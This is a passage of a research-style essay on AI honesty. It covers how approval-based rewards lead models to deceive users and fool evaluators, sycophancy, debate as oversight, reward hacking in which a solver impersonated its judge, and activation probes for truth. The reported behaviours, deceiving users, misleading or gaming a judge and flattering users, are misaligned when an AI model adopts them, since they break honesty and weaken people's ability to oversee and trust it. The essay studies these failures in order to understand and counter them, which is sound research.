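| Grade-school maths: correct | 90% | 85% |
| Harder maths (MATH-500): correct | 72% | 72% |

The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, needed a larger share of unanswerable problems before it learned to decline.

The training contained only maths, but the test also included factual questions. Shi and colleagues interpret the result on these questions as a sign that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. However, all the factual questions were unanswerable, like "where are all aliens located?", and the answerable questions were all maths. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything other than a maths problem would have scored 100% on the factual questions. The study would need answerable factual questions to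 rule this out.

### Accurate models and false reports

Rewarding an agent for results can favour both accurate information inside the agent and false statements to other people. Suppose an agent sells 100 used machines. It gets a reward of 1 for each sale that lasts 30 days and loses 1 for each machine a buyer returns before then. Sixty are sound, 30 have a fault that appears after three months, and 10 have a fault that appears within a week. Buyers refuse any machine the agent describes as faulty.

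| What the agent tells buyers | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| The truth about every machine | 60 |
| "No fault" about every machine | 80 |
| "No fault" about every machine except those with a fast fault | 90 |

The best policy requires the agent to recognise fast faults, so the reward favours accuracy about them. The reward also favours telling 30 buyers something false. The agent may lack the information to know these statements are false, because it treats machines with slow faults like sound ones and never needs to tell them apart.

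Now suppose that the same agent also prices one-year repair contracts and gets more reward when its prices match the actual cost of repairs. It has to learn to recognise slow faults, but this doesn't make it more honest about them, because the reward for sales still favours telling buyers that there are none.

Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar separation in a real model, where a probe could still detect the truth after the model had begun bluffing instead of answering honestly. Rewards based on people's approval can also encourage false answers when people prefer them. An observer wouldn't need a probe for the agent that sells machines, because the prices of its repair contracts would reveal the faults it denies to buyers.

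## Models rewarded for human approval

The agent that sold used machines could profit from false statements because buyers couldn't see slow faults. People who rate a chatbot's answers are often in the same position. They know whether they like an answer but may not be able to tell whether it is true.

### When a pleasing falsehood pays

Suppose an evaluator gives an honest answer a rating of 1. A more confident or more welcome answer gets 1 + m, unless it is false and the evaluator notices, in which case it gets 0. If the evaluator notices with probability q, a pleasing falsehood earns (1 − q)(1 + m) on average. Honesty therefore earns more when

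q > m / (1 + m).

| Extra rating for the pleasing answer (m) | Share of falsehoods the evaluator must catch |
| --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.50 | 33% |
| 1.00 | 50% |

With m = 0.5, for example, a falsehood earns 1.20 if the evaluator catches one in five and 0.75 if the evaluator catches half.

The margin m depends on the question. If the model knows the right answer and can state it plainly, no falsehood is more pleasing than the truth, so even occasional checks make honesty the better strategy. The margin grows when the honest answer is "no" or "I don't know". In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident, slightly wrong answer to an accurate, hedged one, so a chatbot without shipping data will still say when a parcel should arrive. The paper reports no experiment, but other researchers have measured what happens when the honest answer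 is disappointing.

### Telling customers what they hope to hear

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care either way. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turn this into a number. For each statement, they record the model's belief p, which is the probability it gives to "true" in a multiple-choice question, and its claim y, which is 1 if it tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells the user that it is false. The Bullshit Index is

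BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(s(1 − s)).

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average beliefs behind the "true" and "false" claims, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and s is the share of claims that are "true". Suppose a model believes four statements with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it instead asserts the first and third, the index is 0.86. A model that asserted only the two statements it disbelieved would also score 0.01, because a consistent liar's claims depend on its beliefs, but its r would be negative.

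The main experiment took place in a simulated online shop. A customer sees the prices of three products and asks whether they have some feature, such as an OLED screen. The assistant also has a list of the products' features. For the cheapest product, the researchers made the list say that it had the feature, say that it lacked it, or leave it out, which gave 3,600 scenarios. They compared Llama models before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. The results for Llama-3-8b were:

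| What the assistant's list said | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed it after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.285. Cramér's V, a measure of how closely the assistant's claims followed the list, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The smaller Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way.

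The simple model predicts this result. A customer who can see only the price can't catch a false claim about the screen, so q is close to zero and any positive margin is enough for training to reward the false claim. Training also made literally true but misleading answers more common. These are even harder to catch because nothing in them is false. Liang and colleagues estimate that such an answer did nearly twice as much harm to customers' purchases after RLHF as before.

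Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. Their evidence is reasonable but indirect, because the "belief" they measure is itself an output of the trained model. The experiment compares two ways of asking and doesn't examine activations, which post-training can also change. The result does fit Bottman and Oblomkov's finding that a model can bluff while still representing the truth.

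The index is also less informative when a model's beliefs hardly vary. On a second benchmark, the researchers calculated scores only from scenarios where the product had a stated flaw. A model that recognised the flaw every time would have nearly constant beliefs, leaving little variation for its claims to correlate with. The high scores on this benchmark, 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, therefore may not show almost total indifference to the truth.

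### Learning to convince the checker

A model can't always choose between truth and falsehood, because it may not know the answer. Training can then raise approval either by making more answers correct or by making wrong answers more convincing. Let a be the share of answers that are correct and t the chance that the evaluator approves a correct one. The approval rate is

a·t + (1 − a)(1 − q).

Suppose a = 0.5, t = 0.9 and q = 0.6. Raising the share of correct answers by 10 points adds 5 points of approval, and so does lowering q by 10 points. If q has already dropped to 0.4, the same improvement in correctness adds only 3 points, while lowering q by another 10 points still adds 5. The more convincing the errors become, the less approval the model gains by avoiding them. If persuasion is easier to learn than the task itself, the evaluator's ability to judge the answers will get worse as training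 goes on.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports this in two tasks. In the first, a model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. The researchers rewarded the model using either a model of people's verdicts on this task or a general model of the preferences of users who compare chatbots online. In the second task, a model wrote programs, and computing students had ten minutes to test each one. The researchers rewarded this model for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

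| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers became barely more correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. In the simple model, q fell from 0.59 to 0.35, so the margin at which a falsehood becomes advantageous fell from 1.44 to 0.54.

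The students spent slightly longer evaluating programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. In one example, only the trained model's program got past the evaluator, though it passed 27% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58%. On the reading task, the trained model invented more plausible evidence and stopped contradicting itself. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, answers improved and people were misled far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, at least in models with 7 billion parameters.

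It is less clear that these models represented their wrong answers as wrong. The researchers tried a type of probe that had worked almost perfectly on a model trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but on their own model it did little better than guessing. The probe may have been poor, or the model may not have represented its mistakes as mistakes. Training on approval can select convincing errors without any gap between what a model represents and what it outputs. The shop assistant was given the feature list, so its false claims are better evidence of such a gap.

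### Raters who share the mistake

Evaluators are least likely to catch a falsehood they already believe. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them whether or not they are right. When a model repeats a user's own mistake, q is roughly zero, and m is positive because people like to hear that they are right. Wen and colleagues cite 2023 work by Sharma and others in which a model became more sycophantic when it was trained to be helpful. The same work found that people sometimes approve flawed answers because the answers are sycophantic.

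Agreement also changes how people weigh evidence. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 after talking to a single AI adviser or reading a debate between two. An adviser that agreed with someone's initial belief often strengthened it, whether or not it was correct, and people often resisted an adviser that disagreed with them. The correlation between people's final judgments and the facts was 0.20 after talking to one adviser and 0.41 after reading a debate.

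Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't remove the problem. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to judge a "consultant", a model that argues for an assigned answer. The assigned answer was wrong half the time, but GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant in 72% of cases, so it must have accepted at least 44% of the wrong answers. The researchers had to retrain GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts before they could use it as a judge.

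### Sales, votes and engagement

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes training two models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members, who compared two messages at a time and explained which one they preferred. The researchers trained the models on the winning messages. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked for harmful content. The table shows how often it found falsehoods before and after the training that included comments.

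| Falsehood | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresented product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Election disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The paper's abstract emphasises relative increases, including 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter, even though its posts also became more popular. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. In the version with the larger sales gain, deception rose by only 5.7%.

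Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases in the table, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material, and another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. In the one check with human readers, people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons.

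These effects are much smaller than those in the simulated shop, where the assistant came to claim that a product had a missing feature 68% of the time. The audience couldn't check the messages in either experiment, so q was low in both. A difference in the margin probably explains the gap. When a customer insists on an OLED screen and the product lacks one, the assistant must either disappoint or mislead them. The writer of an advertisement can praise features the product really has, so a falsehood adds little.

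### Adding an opponent

Researchers have also found cases where competing for approval favours the truth. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge, who may know much less than they do, picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The idea is that each debater gains by exposing the other's falsehoods.

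In the simple model, an opponent makes the evaluator more likely to catch falsehoods. Suppose the evaluator catches 35% of them unaided and m is 0.8, so that a pleasing falsehood gets an average reward of 1.17 and an honest answer gets 1. If an opponent finds the flaw in 60% of the falsehoods that would have passed, and the evaluator accepts 70% of those objections, the falsehood's average reward drops to 0.68. But the opponent also attacks honest answers. If the evaluator wrongly accepts 20% of these attacks, an honest answer's average reward drops to 0.80, which is still more than the falsehood gets. If the evaluator accepts 40%, it drops to 0.60, which is less.

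*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. A tool marked each of the debaters' quotations as verified if it appeared in the story.

| What the judge had to go on | Human judges correct | GPT-4-Turbo correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question and two possible answers | 60% | 48% |
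| One consultant, wrong half the time | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one a judge would probably like best. GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurately when consultants were. Selecting arguments for approval helped debaters more when their assigned answer was correct, presumably because the story contained better quotations to support it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) similarly found that models argue most convincingly for positions that match their own beliefs.

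Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right. The researchers also assigned the answers, so the experiment tests whether the true answer wins approval, not whether a model would choose to give it.

Arnesen and colleagues trained a small Llama model to win debates against copies of itself on the same kind of question. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, though nobody had trained the debaters to make the judge more accurate. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge did not improve the judge's accuracy. The debaters came to quote nearly twice as much of the story. The consultants mostly repeated themselves, and their success with the trained judge carried over much less well to a different judge.

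The judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant, 75% with two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments, and 77% with debaters who could reply to each other. One-round debates, which allowed no replies, worked as well as two-round debates. Most of the benefit came from reading a case for each side and little came from refutation, which is not quite the explanation the theory gives.

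### Debate with weaker judges

Debate has an easier task when the judge can't see the story, since a debater only has to find the right passage. A judge that can see everything but can't work out the answer needs a different kind of help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this second case with programming and logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mainly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two.

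In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly took the objections on trust and summarised them. Five pairings are too few to show whether success depended on the critic's advantage, the judge's checking or general ability. Further rounds of argument again made no measurable difference.

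*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, is the most direct test of whether debate changes what a model chooses to say. They trained a Gemini model on maths problems, using the votes of a weaker Gemini model, the judge, as the reward. When the model was trained without a debate opponent, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer. The judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

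The researchers then added a critic, whose reward was the share of votes the solution failed to win. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with a reward for verified answers. The gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more in practice because developers who can't measure correctness don't know when to stop training. Even when the prompt told the solver to give wrong answers, training with a critic led it back to correct ones.

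The critic didn't learn to be honest. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words, and they think that without such restrictions, debate training leads to exploiting the judge by default. When they weakened the judge by cutting its reasoning, the critic regularly made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues also describe work from the same year by Wells and others, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

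Results with people are slightly more encouraging than results with weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of little-known scientific and technological questions. They chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while reading a single consultant left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). However, the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

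The people in this study had no verified quotations and no way to look anything up. The same model wrote both sides, and both could sound equally well informed. These conditions probably explain much of the gap between 57.6% and the 88% that human judges reached in the debates about stories.

### What checking costs

An evaluator's chance of catching a falsehood depends partly on how carefully they choose to check. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, an uncaught error costs the evaluator $20, and a careful check finds 70% of errors. Checking an answer is worth 0.1 × 0.7 × $20 = $1.40 on average. Ten minutes of a programmer's time costs more than that, so a check that takes that long isn't worth doing. As models become more accurate, checking is worth even less because there are fewer errors to find. Evaluators may then check less and miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

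This helps explain why similar pressure for approval had such different results. The students who judged programs could have found most errors with enough time, but they relied on a few simple tests, and the model learned to pass such tests. In the debates about stories, the debaters did the searching and software verified the quotations, so the judge had to do neither. A critic makes checking easier only if its objection is easier to verify than the original answer, which often wasn't the case in the maths experiment. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and might still have to solve the problem even after the critic found a real gap in the reasoning.

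Evaluators who can afford only a few checks can make up for it with larger penalties. If a falsehood that gets caught earns −c instead of 0, honesty is the better strategy when

q > m / (1 + m + c).

With m = 0.5 and c = 8.5, the evaluator needs to catch only one falsehood in 20, compared with one in three without the penalty. But the penalty has to fall on real falsehoods. An evaluator who catches 5% of falsehoods and also mistakes 5% of unwelcome truths for errors would punish honesty as often as falsehood. No penalty helps if q is zero, as when the evaluator believes the same myth as the model's training text.

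## What measurements of internal states show

The judges in those experiments could see only what a model wrote. Researchers with access to a model's activations can also use a probe to test whether those activations distinguish true statements from false ones. They would need further evidence to show that the model uses what the probe finds, and still more to show that it has beliefs.

### Early probes and the word "not"

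In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of OPT-6.7B, a language model from Facebook. They had 6,084 labelled statements on six topics, including animals, cities and chemical elements. To check whether what the probes learned carried over to new topics, they trained each one on five topics and tested it on the sixth. The probes did fairly well on the topics they hadn't been trained on.

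Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA-30B and added negated statements. Probes trained on other topics classified 81–83% of scientific statements correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the same kind of probe scored 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the probes' training data raised the score only to 53–60%.

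A probe unaffected by "not" would have scored about 18%, because it would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the original. The probes therefore responded somewhat to negation, but too little to count as detecting truth.

Burns and colleagues (2022) had tried to find truth without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". Exactly one statement in each pair is true, so a probe that measures truth should give the two statements probabilities that add up to 1. If p⁺ is the probability for the affirmative statement and p⁻ the probability for the negated one, the loss for a pair is

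(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises inconsistency. The second penalises hesitation, since a probe could otherwise satisfy the first by answering 0.5 every time. The method averages this loss over all the pairs. Suppose half the affirmative statements are true:

| What the probe does | Loss | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives every statement 0.5 | 0.25 | – |
| Gives true statements 0.99 and false ones 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100% |
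| Gives false statements 0.99 and true ones 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0% |
| Gives affirmative statements 0.99 and negated ones 0.01 | 0.0001 | 50% |

The last three probes have the same loss. Researchers can still use a probe that is always wrong by reversing its answers, but a probe that detects negation doesn't help them identify true statements.

Burns and colleagues reported accuracy above 80% on many datasets, but accuracy was 62% for GPT-J, the only model in their study with the same basic design as LLaMA. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA-30B, the probes reached a low loss but were only 50–57% accurate. At the last layer, they gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so they had mostly learned to detect negation.

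Burns and colleagues had anticipated this problem, so they subtracted each group's average activation, affirmative or negated, from the activations in that group and rescaled the result. This stops a flat boundary from separating the two groups. But Levinstein and Herrmann report results from probes that were small neural networks, which could still use other differences between the groups.

More fundamentally, consistency is a weak constraint. With 1,000 pairs, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to pick one statement from each pair and call it true, all of them consistent. A real probe can produce only some of these patterns, but the loss does not favor the correct one. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes a proof by Farquhar and colleagues (2023) that a probe for an arbitrary feature can match the loss of any probe this method finds. Farquhar and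 colleagues also found in experiments that unsupervised probes failed to recover a model's knowledge when truth was not the most prominent feature.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) returned to using labeled statements, but with a simpler probe. They subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, which gives a direction without further training. Their probes generalized well across their own datasets, but the best direction for statements about cities changed when the statements contained a negation.

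The failures on LLaMA-30B may also be partly due to the choice of layers, since the researchers probed layers 52, 56 and 60 of 60. A commenter on *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a short version of the paper on the forum LessWrong, objected that middle layers handle more abstract features, and reported that the best layer in a Llama model was 22 of 80. In later measurements on seven Qwen2.5 models, the best layer was between 64% and 80% of the way through.

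More recent probes also work on negated statements. Laubrock's probes separated true negated statements from false ones as well as the test could measure. The early results show that a probe can succeed on one kind of sentence without detecting truth, but they don't show that the models lacked the information.

### How the signal grows with training and size

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) measured how well probes read truth from models of different sizes and at different stages of training. Wu and Wei built pairs of true and false statements from a public database of facts. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and its false partner replaces the answer with "United States Marine Corps", which is true of someone else. The statements cover 37 kinds of fact, with up to a million labels to train the probes.

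They define a probe's error as the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen false statement above a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. For two sizes of OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released copies saved during training, a probe that reads one layer at the last token had these errors:

| Stage | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in pre-training (10,000 and 15,000 steps) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
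| End of the first stage of pre-training | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| After post-training | 0.096 | 0.062 |

Most of the improvement comes during pre-training, which is the clearest sign that the separation arises from text prediction. Some of the improvement must come from learning more facts, such as where Darnell served. The model may also get better at representing whether a statement matches what it has learned. Wu and Wei trained a new probe for every checkpoint, so we can't tell from their figures whether the same truth direction persists from one stage to the next.

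Post-training probably changes how accessible the information is more than how many facts the model knows. With only 1,000 labels, the error for the smaller OLMo-3 fell from 0.21 to between 0.14 and 0.16 after post-training. With a million labels, nearly all of the gain came from supervised fine-tuning rather than the later preference training. All seven sizes of Qwen2.5 also improved, but two newer Qwen models with 27 billion parameters did not clearly benefit. Their errors of 0.036 and 0.037 were slightly above the 0.032 that the trend for base models predicts at that size.

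Larger models separate true from false more clearly. Across the seven Qwen2.5 base models, a probe that reads every layer had an error of 0.18 for the smallest and 0.056 for the largest. If N is the number of parameters in billions, the error was close to

0.15 × N^(−0.22),

so each doubling in size cut it by about 14%.

With a million labels, a probe might learn some of the facts itself, but the number of labels needed suggests that, at least for large models, it mainly reads them from the model. To reach an error of 0.20, the probe needed about 310,000 labels on the smallest Qwen2.5 model but only 480 on the largest. A few hundred examples can't teach a probe where thousands of other people worked or were born. At the first layer, even 100,000 labels left the one-layer probe's error between 0.40 and 0.48, so the model's later processing supplies most of what the probe reads.

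As with Pythia, the steady progress may depend partly on the choice of statements. The true answer in each pair is also the one the training text is likely to contain, so a model could do well by recognising familiar pairings of people and facts.

### Unfamiliar wording

If a model represents what a statement means, rewording the statement without changing its meaning should make little difference. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) on ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They added typos and stray punctuation, negated the statements, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them to sound like Yoda in *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have").

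They measured how unfamiliar the new wording was by its perplexity, which is the exponential of the model's average log loss per token. For example, a model that gives each token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. They also trained new probes on the altered statements. A probe trained on normal sentences could fail on altered ones even if the model still separated true statements from false ones well along another direction.

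On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B ranked a true statement above a false one at least 96% of the time. As the statements were altered and their perplexity rose, the probes got worse at telling true from false, and so did the model when asked to judge the statements itself. The same happened on three harder datasets, and just as fast on questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. The probes continued to work fairly well on statements about marketing and sociology, but on world history they started well and got worse quickly. Familiarity with the subject didn't explain the difference.

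Two changes did not fit the pattern. Translation greatly reduced separation without raising perplexity, and negation affected neither. The negation result supports the view that Levinstein and Herrmann found a weakness in the probes rather than in the model.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is shallow and tied to familiar phrasing. The evidence from typos is weaker than this suggests, because enough typos make a sentence hard for anyone to read. Yoda's word order and accurate translation are fairer tests because a reader can still recover the meaning. Larger models separate true from false statements better when the wording is ordinary, but Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested, lost this separation fastest as the statements were altered, while the small Gemma-3 4B lost very little.

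### Several kinds of truth

A general truth direction should work for arithmetic as well as geography, and for lies as well as mistakes. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes trained on one kind of statement work on others in Llama 3.3 70B, using five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgments. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

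The probes scored about 0.55, little better than chance, on two kinds of lie. In the sycophancy test, the model first answered a science question. It then saw the question again with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, the researchers counted the new answer as a lie. But the model may sometimes have believed the supposed expert, in which case its activations could represent the new answer as true.

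In the other test, a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The researchers labelled true statements as lies because they went against what the user had asked for. A probe trained on these labels scored only 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, which is understandable because the labels were reversed. The more surprising result is that ordinary truth probes scored near 0.5 on these statements. If they had continued to track plain truth, they would have scored near zero under the reversed labels. The instruction to be dishonest therefore seems to have disrupted what they measured.

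Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the kinds of truth and lying together, and it worked on all of them. They conclude that general and specific truth directions both exist, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of the two. To support this, they found several general directions at right angles to one another, removed them from the activations, and trained new probes on what was left. Each new probe worked on the kind of statement it was trained on but was close to chance on the others.

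Earlier researchers had taken large angles between probe directions as evidence that models have separate notions of truth. Ying and colleagues show that ordinary angles are misleading, because activations vary much more along some dimensions than others. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another. The probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.92. But they give almost the same verdict on every statement, because they differ only on the axis where little varies. A better measure of the similarity of two probes, w and v, weights each dimension by the covariance of the data, Σ:

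wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw × vᵀΣv).

In the example, this measure gives 0.995. Across pairs of datasets, it explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%.

A direction that separates true statements from false ones in every subject doesn't prove that the model has a general notion of truth. Suppose a model represents truth about geography on one axis and truth about logic on another. A probe that adds the two will work for both subjects, even if the model never adds them itself. Ying and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their general directions.

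Post-training also changes how different kinds of truth relate to each other. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59. Post-training can make true and false ordinary statements easier to separate while making probes trained on those statements less accurate on sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues think this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they show only that the two changes occur together.

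### The effect of context

The truth of many statements depends on the situation. Schouten and colleagues gave Llama 2 and OLMo models a premise about an imaginary picture, such as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by the hypothesis "The children are wet". A probe that detects what the model represents as true in that situation should give the hypothesis a higher probability with this premise than without it. An unrelated premise or random characters should not change the probability.

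The probes responded to relevant premises, but sometimes these shifted their output in the wrong direction, and irrelevant premises often changed it as well. The kinds of error varied with the layer, the model and the data. A probe's score for a sentence therefore depends on more than whether the sentence is true, and a score taken in one context may not apply in another.

A model sometimes needs to be sensitive to context. To continue a story, for example, it has to represent what is true in the story. Schouten and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhu and others, who used linear probes to decode both what a character believed and what was actually true. Similarly, Llama's probe scores for Darwin's false beliefs changed little when it played Darwin. Context could in principle change which of these perspectives a given probe reads.

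### What a failed probe leaves open

A truth probe that works while a model is honest may score far below chance once the model has learned to lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that this drop is not enough to conclude that the model now hides the truth or no longer represents it.

In Jayabahu's game, the prompt states whether an access flag is 0 or 1. The model should report the real value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. With an ally, the truth and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations could be measuring either. With a rival, the two are always opposite, so a probe that measures the answer will rank every case backwards when scored against the truth. In these conversations, a probe's score against the truth and its score against the answer must add up to 1.

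Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true value could still be decoded from them.

The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, so separating truth from the expected answer may not explain all of the improvement. The task is also very easy, because the prompt contains the true value and the probe may read a stored copy of it. In versions where the model had to work the value out, none of the tested models lied reliably. Jayabahu also does not show that the same confusion explains failures other researchers have reported, such as an average score of 0.376 for probes on four models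 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The same reasoning does help explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result. The probes' training data didn't distinguish between whether a sentence is true and whether it would be true without any "not". The two answers are the same for affirmative sentences and opposite for negated ones, so the probes that classified 37–41% of the negated sentences correctly gave outputs that matched the truth of the claims without "not" 59–63% of the time.

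Training a new probe for each condition can also give misleading results. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions to deceive rivals. Under one instruction, a newly trained probe scored 0.080 on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained under an earlier instruction scored 0.986 on the same conversations. Both probes had correctly classified every test conversation with an ally, so their accuracy on honest conversations did not show which would work on dishonest ones.

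### Does the model use the information?

Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can make accurate forecasts by reversing whatever the uncle says. These forecasts come entirely from the uncle, but he neither believes them nor acts on them. A probe may similarly extract accurate answers that play no part in what the model does.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model uses the truth direction by moving its activations along that direction while asking it whether statements were true or false. This made the model more likely to call false statements true, and directions from their difference-of-averages method had the largest effect. The result is good evidence that the model used the direction to answer that question. But a model may use such a representation when asked about truth and not when writing an ordinary email.

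Schouten and colleagues tested whether the model uses a truth direction in its reasoning. They moved the representation of a premise along this direction and measured whether the representation of the hypothesis that followed moved along it too. Their results suggest that it did, so representing "four children are playing in some water" as more or less true affects how true the model represents "the children are wet" to be. They describe the direction as one of the causes, so there may be others.

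Ying and colleagues found that a direction in a model's internal states that is good for detecting truth can still be bad for changing the model's behaviour. On 1,024 factual questions, they measured the ratio of the probability Llama 8B gave to the correct answer to the probability it gave to a wrong answer of the same type. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth multiplied this ratio by about 1.05 on average, while steering along a general direction multiplied it by about 0.93, which made the model slightly worse. Both effects are small, and the steering mostly reinforced answers the model already favoured, rarely turning a wrong answer into a right one.

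This is consistent with the general direction combining separate features that the model itself never combines. But the intervention covered only one layer and one type of question, so it doesn't rule out a general representation of truth. There is some evidence for such a representation in LLaMA3-8B, where false sentences lowered the model's confidence in unrelated facts and steering partly restored it.

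### When a representation counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling an internal state a belief. All are matters of degree.

- Accuracy: the state should mostly be correct on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. They considered asking only for reasonable beliefs, but it is hard to say which false beliefs would be reasonable after reading much of the internet, and true beliefs do more to explain why the model succeeds.
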